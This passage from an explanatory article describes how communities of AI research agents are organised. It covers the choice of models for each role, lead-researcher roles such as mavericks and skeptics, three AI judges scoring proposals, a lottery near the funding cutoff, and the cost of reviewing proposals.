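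It also matters which agents run on which model. The diamond laboratory used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but for different jobs. All the proposals came from GPT-5.6, so the mix couldn't make them more varied. The manager that noticed the repetition ran on Claude Opus 5. A different model may be better at spotting another's habits, but nobody tested whether a GPT manager would have done as well. In Station, agents running on three companies' models chose their own questions, but Du and Chung didn't compare them with a group running on one model. Mixing models can also lower quality if some are weaker at research.

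### Rules for a whole community

The society of researchers that Asaria and colleagues built uses rules about who proposes research and who gets funded to try to maintain variety. Each lead researcher has a role and a risk tolerance, which sets how far it will stray from its laboratory's subject. "Mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend directions that already show results, and "skeptics" try to replicate or refute what others have found. But these roles are instructions to a language model, and several copies told to be mavericks may all propose the same bold idea.

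Funding determines which ideas survive. Three AI judges score every proposal separately: one on method, one on value for money and one on boldness. On a 100-point scale, the method and value judges' average scores were within a point of each other, while the boldness judge's average was about 12 points lower. Asaria and colleagues say either bold proposals are scarce or the boldness judge is too harsh. If the panel averaged the scores, a judge that was equally harsh on every proposal wouldn't change which ones won. Variety would suffer only if the panel as a whole marked unusual proposals down more than ordinary ones.

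The design also allows for a lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff, to keep early winners from getting every grant on reputation. Suppose there is money for 20 projects. The panel could fund the top 15 and draw the other five from the next 20, each of which would have a 25% chance. Some slightly better proposals would lose to slightly worse ones, but a panel probably can't reliably tell the 16th-best proposal from the 35th.

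The community still concentrated on one way of training language models despite these rules, but a later call for proposals that named no direction also drew work on unrelated topics. Asaria and colleagues plan to measure how varied the funded projects are across topics and roles.

Reviewing proposals could come to take more resources than any other step. One small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals, because agents can write them with very little effort. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee, a limit on proposals from each laboratory, or a quick first screening. Quick screening may reduce variety the most, because an unusual idea often takes longer to judge than a familiar one.
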